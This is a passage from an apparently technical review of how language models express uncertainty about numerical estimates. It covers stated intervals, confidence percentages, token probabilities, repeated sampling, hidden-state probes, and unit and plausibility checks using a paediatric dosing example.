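For wide intervals, the width almost completely determines the recorded error. If the lower bound isn't negative, the midpoint is at least half the width. Dividing by the true value and subtracting 1 gives a lower limit:

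relative error of midpoint ≥ relative width / 2 − 1

If the interval contains the true value, the midpoint can't be further from it than half the width:

relative error of midpoint ≤ relative width / 2

An interval that contains the true value and is ten times as wide as that value therefore has a recorded error between 400% and 500%, whatever the model's best guess was. Most intervals in the benchmark contain the true value.

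Dividing by the true value adds to the trend, as the section on scoring showed.

None of this matters much for narrow intervals. For example, GPT-5.1's forecast for the population of Montreal was 4.76 million, and the midpoint of its range was 4.74 million. If intervals that are 30% wide go with larger errors than intervals that are 5% wide, the effect is real. But a mean relative error depends mostly on the largest errors, where the midpoint is most misleading. The paper's trend is probably partly real and partly an artifact of using the midpoint, and we can't tell from the plot how much is due to each.

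### A cleaner test

Both problems would disappear if width were measured as log₁₀(upper / lower), which doesn't involve the true value, and error as |log₁₀(median / truth)|, using the model's own median. The correlation between width and error would then be free of the artefact. In the table above, all four log errors are zero, so there would be no variation in error to correlate with width.

Qin and Andriushchenko could run this test on answers they have already collected, because they asked for a median as well as the two bounds in the agentic setting.

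The median should come from the same response as the interval, because asking for uncertainty can change the estimate. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) asked for five candidate answers to probability problems, either alone or with a weight for each. Asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Using the weights to average the candidates made almost no difference to the error, so the increase came from asking for them.

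Coverage within groups of intervals of similar log width would then show whether the wide intervals are wide enough. Grouping by width is fair because the width, unlike the size of the true answer, is part of the model's output.

For example, suppose that half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and that the log errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on the easy questions and 0.5 on the hard ones. A calibrated model would give 90% intervals that extend 0.16 each way on the easy questions and 0.82 on the hard ones. The table compares this model with three others.

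| Model's intervals | Coverage, narrow ones | Coverage, wide ones |
|---|---|---|
| Right widths | 90% | 90% |
| Right order, all half as wide as they should be | 59% | 59% |
| Right order, but too similar (0.2 and 0.4 each way) | 95% | 58% |
| The right two widths, assigned at random | 58% | 95% |

Doubling the width of all the second model's intervals would fix them. The third model's intervals are also wider on harder questions, but they need to be stretched by a larger factor on hard questions than on easy ones. The fourth model's interval widths are unrelated to how hard the questions are. Its narrow intervals miss far more often than its wide ones, which is dangerous because the narrow ones look the most trustworthy. The third and fourth models both have average coverage of about 77%.

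### Averages that nobody has published

*OpenEstimate* avoids some of these difficulties by asking for a whole probability distribution, whose standard deviation is the model's uncertainty. Renda and colleagues wanted quantities that a model could reason about but couldn't have memorised, so they calculated averages for randomly chosen groups from three large datasets (salaries from the jobs site Glassdoor, company finances from Pitchbook, and the American health survey NHANES). One question asks for the mean weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level.

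A group can have up to three such conditions, and each must shift the average by at least 5%. The result is 178 statistics: 43 from Glassdoor, 61 from Pitchbook and 74 from NHANES. The true values come from samples, so they have some error of their own.

The researchers judge accuracy by comparing the model's estimate with one based on a few real data points, such as the salaries in five randomly chosen job postings. The table shows how often the estimate from OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth.

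| Data points | Glassdoor | Pitchbook | NHANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 51% | 74% |
| 10 | 22% | 51% | 60% |
| 20 | 13% | 49% | 47% |
| 30 | 9% | 51% | 38% |

The paper's overall figure is about five data points, but the number differs widely between subjects. In this table, o4-mini's estimates were worth fewer than five data points on salaries and between 10 and 20 on health. The Pitchbook column is odd because 30 data points were no harder to beat than five. This is probably because a few giant companies dominate the averages, and samples of five and 30 both usually miss them.

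The models' distributions were too narrow. In a normal distribution, 80% of the probability lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean. The best models needed up to two standard deviations to cover 80% of the true values in Glassdoor and NHANES, and three in Pitchbook. To cover 80% within 1.28 standard deviations, their stated standard deviations would have to be up to 1.6 times as large in Glassdoor and NHANES and 2.3 times as large in Pitchbook.

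Renda and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between uncertainty and error for each model in each dataset. They show the coefficients only as colours on a chart. They interpret these to mean that uncertainty was a good guide to accuracy in NHANES but not necessarily in the other two datasets, and that the correlations depended more on the dataset than on the model.

That second finding is surprising if the correlation measures how well models can judge their own errors, because a better model should then do better everywhere. It is less surprising if the correlation comes from how the questions are built.

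### Do units inflate the correlation?

NHANES contains quantities in very different units. Total cholesterol is around 190 milligrams per decilitre, while blood mercury is around 1 microgram per litre. A 5% error is about 10 for cholesterol and 0.05 for mercury, and a model with 5% uncertainty will state similar standard deviations. If the researchers correlated the raw errors with the raw standard deviations, both would tend to be larger for cholesterol questions than for mercury questions, even if the model's standard deviations were no larger for its less accurate cholesterol answers.

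The size of this effect depends on the number of variables. Suppose there are G variables with equally many questions each, their scales don't overlap, and uncertainty is unrelated to error within each variable. With many questions per variable, the expected rank correlation is about:

correlation ≈ 1 − 1/G²

*OpenEstimate* includes averages over whole datasets as well as over groups, and the number of whole-dataset averages shows how many variables each dataset has. The formula gives 0.99 for NHANES (14 variables), 0.94 for Pitchbook (four) and 0 for Glassdoor (one).

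The results partly fit this pattern. NHANES, with the most variables, has the strongest correlations. Glassdoor has weak ones, and differences in units can't strengthen them because every question is about a salary. But Pitchbook should also have strong correlations and doesn't. Either its four variables overlap a lot in scale, or the researchers removed the units before calculating the correlations. They may well have removed them, since the same chart expresses both uncertainty and error as unitless ratios to the five-sample estimate. The strong result in NHANES could therefore be real or an artefact. The code and questions are public, so anyone could check by calculating the correlations within each variable.

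Comparing only quantities of the same kind avoids this problem. *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (2026) does this with chemical properties. It asks models for a measured value and a standard deviation, then ranks 150 molecules at a time by stated uncertainty and by absolute error. The models tend to reuse the same round numbers, so a typical set of 150 molecules has only 30 different standard deviations. This repetition barely limits the correlation between the two rankings, which could still reach 0.999 if the 30 values were equally common. With only three equally common values, the limit would be 0.94.

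The study also calculates how much the typical error falls when a user keeps only the half of the molecules with the smallest stated uncertainties. A chemist who can measure the other half in the laboratory will find this reduction easier to interpret than a correlation.

### Hard subjects and hard questions

The remaining evidence suggests that models can identify which kinds of question are hard for them, but there is much weaker evidence that they can identify which of their answers are bad within one kind of question.

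Bahaj and colleagues make the case for the first ability in an appendix. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini ignored the confidence level in the prompt, but their intervals did differ in length between the three sets of questions. To compare lengths across units, the researchers used this score:

relative length = (upper − lower) / (larger of |upper| and |lower|)

On average, the intervals were longest on the financial questions, shorter on the medical ones and shortest on MMLU's general exam questions. The misses were also furthest from the truth in finance and closest in MMLU. The researchers conclude that the models can't adjust their confidence on request but are somewhat aware of what they don't know.

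This is plausible, particularly if the models had to answer the financial questions without the reports they refer to. A model that widens its interval because the company's name is missing is responding to an important gap in the question. But the comparison has only three data points, one for each set of questions, and they would fall in the right order by chance one time in six.

The way the score is calculated also favours finance. An interval between positive numbers cannot score above 1 (10 to 20 scores 0.5, and 1 to 1,000 scores 0.999), but one that straddles zero can. For example, −5 to 5 scores 2. Answers about growth or changes in profit can be negative, so intervals that straddle zero are more likely in finance than in medicine. This would raise finance's average score regardless of what the models knew.

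Even if the ordering is real, it is little evidence that a model can tell how large its error will be on a single question, because the model could give one standard width to every financial question and another to every medical one. Suppose that in the earlier example all the hard questions are about finance and all the easy ones are about medicine. A model that set its widths by subject alone would get a width–error correlation of 0.65, which is higher than the 0.55 or so that accurate uncertainties gave in the simulation by Rasmussen and colleagues. The correlation would disappear if it were calculated separately for each subject.

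The same objection applies to the upward trend in QuantSightBench, whose questions cover eight subject areas and many scales. Sports scores and casualty figures differ so much in predictability that a model could produce a real trend just by recognising the type of question. Such a trend would still be useful to someone who asks about many different things, but not to a hospital that asks for the carbohydrate content of a thousand lunches and needs to know which twenty answers are badly off.

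A test on photographs of pavements is closer to the hospital's problem. *Can VLMs Reliably Assess Sidewalk Accessibility Attributes from Pedestrian-Level Imagery?* (Lieu, Cadoni and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 514 photographs from Seoul and asked them to estimate measurements that surveyors had taken on site, such as the pavement's width and slope. All questions of one type used the same wording and unit, so differences in subject or scale could not create a correlation.

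This study calculated intervals from the spread of repeated answers rather than from bounds the models stated, so the result doesn't directly apply to stated bounds. The intervals behaved like the random widths in the fourth row of the earlier table. The 90% intervals missed the measured value in 53% to 83% of cases overall. They missed in up to 96% of cases for the photographs on which a model's answers agreed most closely, where the intervals were therefore narrowest. All four models overestimated the width of the pavement, a shared bias like the one in the cheese sandwich estimates.

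Lieu and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Groot and Valdenegro-Toro in which models that interpret images did state their own means, standard deviations and intervals. Lieu and colleagues report that these were almost uninformative about the models' errors.

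## What token probabilities, repeated answers and hidden states reveal

Besides asking for an interval, users can look for a model's uncertainty by asking for a confidence percentage, reading the probabilities the model computes for each token, or repeating the question to see whether the answer changes. With an open model, researchers can also examine its internal calculations.

### A percentage needs a tolerance

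If a model says "The Nile is 6,650 km long, and I am 80% confident", the 80% must be the chance that its answer is close enough, since the river is almost certainly not exactly 6,650 km long. But nobody has told the model how close the answer has to be. Claude's confidence of about 0.80 in its estimates for both the cookie and the cheese sandwich has the same problem. Its typical estimate was right for both foods with a tolerance of 15 grams, but only for the cookie with a tolerance of 5 grams.

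The LifeEval test in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a person's sex and current age and asks it to guess their age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability that any guess falls within each of these ranges.

These are the averages over 11 models at the narrowest and widest tolerances:

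| Tolerance | Stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models look overconfident at the first tolerance and underconfident at the second, so testing only one would be misleading. Across the two rows, the models overstated the chances of both very small and large errors. Their stated figures imply a 34% chance of being almost exactly right, when the true chance was about 10%, and a 19.5% chance of being off by more than 20 years, when the true chance was about 8%.

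The models differed greatly, which the averages don't show. Michael and colleagues calculated how steeply overconfidence rises as a question gets harder. The slope is 0 for a model that adjusts its confidence perfectly and about 1 for a model that gives the same confidence at every difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, the oldest Claude model in the test, had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly changed with the tolerance. The slope was 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1. The correlation between stated confidence and actual probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six.

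This is the best result for stated confidence in this section, but LifeEval is an unusually easy test. A model can learn from published data how much human lifespans vary, so it can estimate that a guess about when a stranger will die may be 20 years off without detecting any gap in its own knowledge. It would have to detect such a gap to assign low confidence to a vitamin dose it has recalled incorrectly.

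### What stated confidence follows

On questions with right and wrong answers, stated confidence seems to be a better predictor of whether a model will commit to its answer than of whether the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to reply "I don't know".

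Kumaran measured both predictions by AUROC. For correctness, this is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In four models that did not reason before answering, the AUROC for correctness was 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence ratings on a scale of verbal labels and 0.62 to 0.80 for the probabilities of the answer tokens. Across all the experiments, stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 on average, while token probabilities showed no such gap.

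Token probabilities lost their advantage in reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of seven comparisons. None of these experiments measured how far off the wrong answers were. Large errors might be easier to detect than small ones, but a score that barely separates right answers from wrong ones isn't a promising basis for estimating the size of an error.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that stated confidence also changes with the format of the request and can't be treated as a stable property of the model. The paper compared three formats, including one that asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 and one that let the model answer or pass. In the answer-or-pass format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored zero, so answering had a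 better expected score than passing only above 67% confidence.

### Asking for a standard deviation

A standard deviation is in the same units as the answer, so it doesn't require a tolerance. But models can give a default value. In *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025), GPT-4o estimated a correlation coefficient 50 times without any context, giving a standard deviation each time. The estimate was always zero, and the standard deviation was 0.1 in 46 of the 50 answers.

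When asked what sample size it was assuming, GPT-4o answered 100 every time. This is consistent with a standard deviation of about 0.1, since a sample of 100 gives 1/√99 when the true correlation is zero. But someone who knows nothing about two variables should allow for correlations far outside ±0.1. The model had no information about the variables, so it is unsurprising that the figure didn't vary.

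Stated standard deviations track errors better when the prompt contains real information. *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* tested seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on three chemical datasets that the models apparently hadn't memorised. Each prompt contained between 30 and 1,000 molecules with their measured values, followed by a new molecule. The rank correlation between standard deviation and error was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and never above 0.46. Statistical methods trained on the same molecules did about as well. The models may not be far below what is possible, since even accurate uncertainties had rank correlations of only 0.31 to 0.55 with error in simulations by Rasmussen and colleagues.

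The measured values in these datasets are already base-10 logarithms, so the errors are log errors. On a dataset of antiviral drug candidates, keeping only the half of the molecules with the smallest stated uncertainties lowered a typical model's error by 16% to 32%, depending on the number of examples. The same step lowered the best statistical method's error by up to 51%.

The paper also suggests that the models base their stated uncertainty on how unfamiliar a molecule looks. With 30 examples, the correlation between a molecule's similarity to its closest example and the stated standard deviation was −0.56, while the correlation between similarity and the actual error was only −0.21. Giving larger uncertainties to unfamiliar molecules is a sensible rule of thumb, but the models relied on it more than the errors justified.

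### Entropy ignores distance

A model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The usual summary of these probabilities is their *entropy*:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Entropy is 0 bits if one option is certain and 1 bit if two options are equally likely. It depends only on the probabilities, not on what the options are. That is enough for choosing between Paris and Lyon, but it doesn't measure the size of a numerical error.

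| Equally likely answers | Entropy | Standard deviation of the log answers |
|---|---|---|
| 99 and 101 | 1 bit | 0.004 |
| 99 and 1,000,000 | 1 bit | 2.0 |
| All whole numbers from 96 to 103 | 3 bits | 0.01 |

The two answers in the first row are 0.009 apart on the log scale and the two in the second are 4 apart, yet both pairs have the same entropy. The eight answers in the third row agree to within 8%, but their entropy is three times that of the two answers that differ by a factor of 10,000. A user who relied on low entropy would therefore trust the answers with the much larger spread.

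The probabilities a model assigns to single digits are a weak guide to the size of its error. *DEL* (2026), a paper on training models to handle numbers, finds that these probabilities are scattered and only weakly follow numerical order. If 7 is the most likely digit, 6 and 8 aren't necessarily the next most likely.

### The order of magnitude comes last

Some models, such as Llama 2, write numbers one digit at a time. Suppose such a model splits all its probability between two answers, 3000 and 3000000. It gives each of the first four digits a probability of 100%, because both numbers start with 3000. Its uncertainty about a factor of a thousand appears only at the next step, where it either stops or writes another zero.

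Token probabilities can also be split when the possible answers are close. A model that gives 999 and 1001 equal probability is split evenly between 9 and 1 for the first digit, although the two answers differ by only 0.2%. Scientific notation doesn't help, since the exponent in 3 × 10^6 also comes last.

According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek showed users only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and only for the sequence the model actually wrote. If the answer is 999, the user can see that 1 was an alternative first digit, but not whether that 1 would have led to, say, 1001 or 1000000.

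The probability of a whole answer, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, isn't a reliable guide to correctness either. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) compared repeated answers to the same question. On most of its benchmarks, the more probable answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The exception was MATH500, a set of mathematics problems.

### FermiEval's way round the problem

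*LLMs are Overconfident* avoids digit-by-digit writing by asking only for the exponent. Most of the uncertainty about the order of magnitude is then in the first token. The method builds an interval like this:

1. Ask the question and require a whole number as the only response, where 6 means 10^6.
2. Read the probabilities of the 20 most likely first tokens, and rescale those of the whole numbers so that they add up to 100%.
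3. Starting with the most likely number, add numbers to a set until their total probability exceeds the target, such as 90%.
4. Take the smallest and largest numbers in the set as the bounds.

Suppose the model's token probabilities for the exponent are 60% for 5, 25% for 6, 8% for 4 and 4% for 15, with the rest spread over other numbers. The first three add up to 93%, so the 90% interval runs from 10^4 to 10^6. A 95% interval must also include 15, so it runs from 10^4 to 10^15, which is nine orders of magnitude wider because of one token with a probability of 4%.

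The researchers could test the method only on GPT-4o mini, because the other companies didn't reveal enough token probabilities. The table compares the method with the intervals the model stated. Lower scores are better.

| Target | Coverage, stated | Coverage, tokens | Interval score, stated | Interval score, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.92 | 33.32 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.58 | 52.70 |
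| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.57 | 191.03 |

Coverage improved by at least 22 points at every level. It may be close to the measurable maximum, because if answer keys were wrong as often as in realFP, even perfectly calibrated intervals would reach only 85%, 90% and 94%.

Yet the interval score at the 90% level got worse, even though the share of misses fell from 37% to 15%. The intervals must have become much wider, the remaining misses must have landed much further outside them, or both. If the widths had stayed the same, the remaining misses would have to be about three times as far from the bounds as before. If the misses were no further out than before, the intervals would have to span more than 20 orders of magnitude on average. The paper doesn't report the widths, so the actual result could lie anywhere between these two cases.

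Stray tokens would explain wide intervals. Negative exponents might explain why some intervals are far from the true value, because models usually write a minus sign as a separate token. If the first token for 10^−5 is only a minus sign, step 2 may discard it and leave an interval of positive exponents. The paper doesn't explain how it handles negative exponents.

It also describes an optional adjustment that flattens or sharpens the probabilities, using a setting chosen on 500 training questions. It is unclear whether the published coverage includes this adjustment. If it does, some of the improvement comes from choosing the setting using the right answers to similar questions.

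### How reasoning hides uncertainty

The methods compared in the table also differ in whether GPT-4o mini could reason first. It could reason briefly before it stated an interval, but it had to give the exponent for the token method immediately. Skipping the reasoning may have made its uncertainty more visible.

Michael and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared stated confidence with token probabilities. If a model has already written "therefore the answer should be C", that sentence heavily biases the probability of C in its final answer, so the probability mostly measures whether the model will copy its own conclusion. The same would happen with a numerical estimate if the model had already written "so there are about 10^12 fish".

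Appendix G of *LLMs are Overconfident* turns this idea into a quantity called the *tunnel index*:

tunnel index = entropy of the answer − average entropy after one chain of reasoning

In the ocean fish example, suppose a model assumes a depth of 10 metres half the time and answers 10^12, and assumes 100 metres the other half and answers 10^13. The entropy of the answer is 1 bit before the model starts reasoning and 0 after either chain of reasoning, so the tunnel index is 1 bit.

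The remedy is to generate several chains of reasoning and average the resulting probabilities. The appendix defines a version of the index for m chains, which subtracts the entropy of that average. This index is, on average, at most as large as the original, and equal to it when m is 1. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of an average is never below the average of the entropies, and averaging several chains can only raise the entropy subtracted. The appendix's theorem has the inequality the wrong way round, stating that the index is on average at least as large as the original for any m.

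The fish show the difference:

| Chains averaged | Average tunnel index |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 0.5 bits |
| 3 | 0.31 bits |
| Very many | 0 bits |

Two chains are equally likely to assume the same depth, which leaves the index at 1, or different depths, which lowers it to 0. The theorem as printed implies that no row could be below 1 bit. The mistake doesn't affect the practical advice, because the appendix later explains that more samples reduce the index.

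The index is built from entropy, so, like entropy, it doesn't measure how far apart the answers are. Its value would be the same if the second chain had led to 10^20 fish.

### The spread of repeated answers

Sampling whole answers avoids many of these problems. Each attempt follows its own chain of reasoning and ends in a complete number, so the order of magnitude is always visible. The method also works with any model, including those whose token probabilities are unavailable. The user takes the logarithm of each answer and measures the spread, either as a standard deviation or as the range that contains the middle 90%. Repeating the reasoning is important because resampling only the final number after one fixed chain would mostly produce the same conclusion.

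Suppose that five attempts give 38, 40, 42, 45 and 41,000 milligrams. The standard deviation of their base-10 logarithms is 1.3, a clear warning of a problem. Four answers agree closely and the fifth is about a thousand times larger, so it probably contains a unit error. Taking the median, 42, is a good way to exclude that error, but a measure of spread that ignores outliers would also remove the warning.

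Asking a model the same question repeatedly reveals an error only if the model doesn't make it every time. If the model confuses the units in 20% of its attempts, five attempts have a 67% chance of including at least one such error. If it has misunderstood which unit the question asks for, it will make the same error in every attempt and the answers will agree.

Izzard and colleagues, who collect nutritional data with language models, therefore use the spread of repeated answers only as a first filter. They flag quantities for which the answers vary widely. Even when the answers agree, the value must pass separate checks before anyone relies on it.

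### How much of the error the spread can show

Errors that repeat across attempts limit what the spread can show. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two attempts, N attempts contain as much information as this number of independent ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

The result stays below 1/ρ however large N becomes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimated correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when models repeatedly classified the same items, which made ten classifications equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Numerical answers seem similar. On the FermiEval questions, a typical open model's answers shared 89% of their error variance, so any number of attempts is equivalent to at most 1.12 independent ones.

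The same 89% means that the spread of a model's answers reflects only 11% of the error variance. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the range covering the middle 90% of those answers would include the true value only about 44% of the time. The best coverage in the pavement study by Lieu and colleagues was similar, at 47%.

A model's repeated answers can vary widely and still share an even larger error. In *Burn Extent and Fitzpatrick Skin Tone Assessment from Clinical Photographs*, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026) asked three models five times each what percentage of a photograph was covered by a burn. The five answers for a typical photograph differed by 5 to 25 percentage points, depending on the model. Averaging them lowered the average error by only 0.2 to 2.2 points, although it should have removed most of the variation. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average error of 18.8 points and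 overestimated the burn in 148 of the 153 photographs, so asking it again would mostly produce another overestimate.

Stable averages are even weaker evidence. In *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error*, Li (2026) had eight models use photographs taken before and after each meal to estimate how much energy people had eaten. Li repeated the test twice on 100 of the 802 meals, and no model's average error changed by more than 1.4 percentage points between runs. But a model whose errors were completely random would also have about the same average error each time.

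Gemini 3.8 Flash had the narrowest range of errors for a whole day's food. It underestimated the total energy of all the meals by only 2.2%, but most of its errors for single days fell between −28% and +27%.

### Does the spread rank the errors?

The spread of repeated answers might still be largest where the errors are largest. *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* tests this by asking for every prediction three times. For each combination of model, dataset and number of examples, it compares how well the model's stated standard deviation and the spread of the three predictions rank the errors.

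On the three datasets that the models hadn't memorised, the spread was better in only 8 of 126 combinations, and combining the two signals made no difference on average. This is rather discouraging for repeated sampling, but twenty attempts might have ranked the errors much better than three did. A standard deviation calculated from three values is typically off by about half, and all three predictions were identical for up to a third of the molecules in a combination.

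The fourth dataset covers how well substances dissolve in water, and six of the seven models had memorised some of its values. On this dataset, unlike the others, the spread tracked error better than the stated standard deviation in most combinations (24 of 42). For Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the longest list of examples, the rank correlation with error was 0.65 for the spread and 0.40 for the stated standard deviation. Sonnet gave three identical predictions for 38% of the molecules whose values at least one model could recall, and for 18% of the rest.

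The spread therefore seems to be a better indicator of recall than of an estimate's quality. Sonnet's stated uncertainties differed too little between the recalled molecules and the others. Its typical error was 0.42 times the stated standard deviation on the recalled molecules and 1.27 times on the others, so it was underconfident about what it remembered and overconfident about the rest. Repeated sampling could look just as good in a test on public Fermi questions, because the model may remember some of the answers.

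### Reading the forecast before the model writes it

As a model reads a text, each of its layers converts every token into a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. Researchers can train a small predictor, called a probe, to estimate a particular quantity from these lists. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained probes to predict what number a model would write before it had written the first digit.

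The researchers gave Llama-2-7B, an older open model from Meta, series of numbers separated by commas and had it generate the next number. The series followed waves, bell curves and random noise, on scales from ±1 to ±10,000. For each of about 66,000 series, the researchers sampled 100 continuations and saved the hidden states of the last eight layers at the final comma, which gave the probe 32,768 input values per series.

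A simple probe would struggle with such different scales, because a 1% error on 8,000 counts for far more than a completely wrong answer on 0.8. The study's probe therefore has two parts. One predicts the order of magnitude, and the other predicts the value divided by that power of ten. For 4,200, the first should give 3 and the second 4.2.

The first part of the probe predicted the right exponent more than 90% of the time. The model has therefore largely determined the order of magnitude before it starts to write the number, even though the order of magnitude becomes visible only late in the written number. The probe also recovered the finer digits. On the series between −1 and 1, its average squared error in predicting the mean of the 100 samples was 0.006, compared with 0.035 when the average of the numbers in the series was used as the prediction.

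### Seven quantiles of the model's own answers

To recover the uncertainty as well, Piskorz and colleagues used the pinball loss to train a second probe to predict seven quantiles of the 100 samples: 2.5%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% and 97.5%. These quantiles give a median and 50%, 90% and 95% intervals from a single reading of the series.

The probe's intervals contained close to the intended share of Llama's samples. Across the different scales, the 50% intervals contained 48% to 53% of the samples, the 90% intervals about 91%, and the 95% intervals 95% to 96%. The predicted interquartile range also rose and fell with the actual one, so the probe could distinguish series on which Llama's answers varied widely from those on which they were close together.

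This coverage is far better than any stated interval has reached, but it measures how often the intervals contained the model's own answers. Piskorz and colleagues did not test how often they contained the true next number in the series. They compared only the single predictions with the truth. The mean of Llama's samples had an average squared error of 0.056, about nine times the probe's error in predicting that mean, so the probe predicted Llama's forecast much more accurately than Llama predicted the series.

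Even a perfect probe of this kind would not have revealed Claude's error about the cheese sandwich, because it would have given a very narrow interval around the repeated wrong answer. The probe does save time, because its single prediction was about as accurate as the average of 20 to 25 samples.

Probes also work less well on unfamiliar data. Piskorz and colleagues repeated the experiment on 31 real datasets, such as US births and airline passenger numbers. Probes trained on part of every dataset produced 90% intervals that contained 88.5% of the model's samples. The figure fell to 82% on datasets left out of training, and to 68% for a probe trained only on artificial series. Fermi questions would probably be harder still, because they share neither a format nor a scale.

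A probe could instead be trained on the distance between the model's answer and the truth, as the critics in a later section are. Kumaran's experiments, which used multiple-choice questions, only partly answer whether hidden states contain much information about that distance. One probe read the hidden states of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, just after the model had answered. It predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether Gemma would later stand by its answer. A probe trained to predict whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66, about the same as Gemma's stated confidence and token probabilities combined.

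## Whether unit checks and plausibility checks catch order-of-magnitude mistakes

Comparing repeated answers and asking for intervals can both miss a unit mistake that a model makes every time, but the mistake may still be visible in the answer. For example, a 400-millilitre dose cannot come from a 50-millilitre bottle.

### Which check can catch which mistake

A *dimension* is a kind of quantity, such as length, mass or time. A *dimension check* tests whether a calculation produces the right kind of quantity, but it doesn't distinguish milligrams from kilograms because both are masses. A *unit check* is stricter because it tracks the units through the calculation and includes the conversion factors. A *plausibility check* compares the number with other knowledge about the world.

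| Mistake | Example | Size | Dimension check | Other checks that can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dimension | Leaving the child's weight out of a dose per kilogram | Varies | Catches it | Unit check |
| Right dimension, wrong prefix | Milligrams for micrograms | 1,000 | Passes it | Unit check, if the correct unit is still attached to the input; a known bound |
| Wrong conversion factor | Multiplying feet by 3.28 to get metres, instead of dividing | 11 | Passes it | Unit check with a fixed conversion table; asking again in other units |
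| Dropped zero | 3,000 for 30,000 | 10 | Passes it | Working backwards |
| Wrong input fact | The tonnage of cement for that of concrete | Varies | Passes it | A second route that uses different facts |
| Wrong formula, right dimensions | Diameter for radius in the volume of a sphere | 8 | Passes it | A second route; a known bound |

A dimension check reliably catches only errors that give a quantity the wrong dimension. *Text2Model* (2025), which tests how well language models write equations for chemical reactors, has a separate error category for equations that mix units such as joules and calories. A calorie is about 4.2 joules, but both units measure energy, so a dimension check would accept such an equation, while a unit check would catch the error.

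Translating a number can add or drop zeros. Chinese has a word for ten thousand and builds large numbers from it, so 30 million is "three thousand ten-thousands". In *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (2025), models translated numbers with large units correctly only 82% of the time from English to Chinese and 78% from Chinese to English.

### A tenfold mistake caught and a thousandfold mistake missed

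Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, gave nurses and three language models nine dosing questions. In one of them, a child weighs 10 kg and needs 10 mg of dipyrone, a painkiller, per kilogram. The bottle holds 50 ml and has 1.25 g of the drug in every 5 ml, or 250 mg per ml. The right volume is:

10 mg/kg × 10 kg ÷ 250 mg/ml = 0.4 ml

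If a model forgets the weight, it gets:

10 mg/kg ÷ 250 mg/ml = 0.04 ml/kg

The answer is a volume per kilogram, but the question asks for a volume, so a dimension check catches the mistake. The number is ten times too small.

Now suppose the model includes the weight but reads 1.25 g as 1.25 mg. The concentration becomes 0.25 mg per ml, and the result is:

10 mg/kg × 10 kg ÷ 0.25 mg/ml = 400 ml

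An answer of 400 ml is a volume, so it passes the dimension check even though it is a thousand times too large. A unit check would prevent the mistake if the software copied "1.25 g" directly from the label and did the conversion. If the model typed "1.25 mg" into the software, the unit check would also pass 400 ml.

In a study by Levin and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o and a Claude model got all nine questions right, while 101 nurses averaged 93%. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, got six right. The researchers scored every answer as right or wrong, so the results don't show whether Llama's wrong doses were off by 10% or by a factor of ten.

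### Testing whether a number is plausible

**Comparing the answer with a known bound.** The bottle holds 50 ml, which rules out a dose of 400 ml. The true dose is 0.4 ml, so this bound still allows 4 ml, a tenfold overdose, and 40 ml, a hundredfold one. It catches only answers that are more than 125 times too large, and none that are too small. The maximum safe dose for a child of that weight would be a much better bound.

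**Taking a second, independent route.** Someone could estimate the number of fish in the sea from the volume of water, as in the earlier example, and again from the annual catch. A large disagreement suggests a slip, but rough estimates also disagree without one. Suppose that each route has a spread of 0.67 orders of magnitude, like the product of five factors in the section on Fermi questions. The difference between the two then has a spread of √2 × 0.67 = 0.95. To keep false alarms at 5%, the check can only flag differences of more than 1.86 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 72. If one of the estimates contains a slip, the chance of catching it is:

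| Size of slip | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | 18% |
| Factor of 100 | 56% |
| Factor of 1,000 | 89% |

A second rough estimate therefore usually catches milligrams written for micrograms but often misses a dropped zero. If each estimate had a spread of only 0.1 in log10 units (about 25%), the same rule would catch nearly every tenfold error.

One check is to work backwards from the answer. A dose of 0.4 ml contains 0.4 × 250 = 100 mg of dipyrone, which is the ordered 10 mg per kilogram for a 10 kg child. A dose of 4 ml would give 100 mg per kilogram, so the check catches a misplaced decimal point. But it doesn't catch the misread label, because if the model uses the wrong concentration of 0.25 mg per ml again, 400 ml also contains 100 mg.

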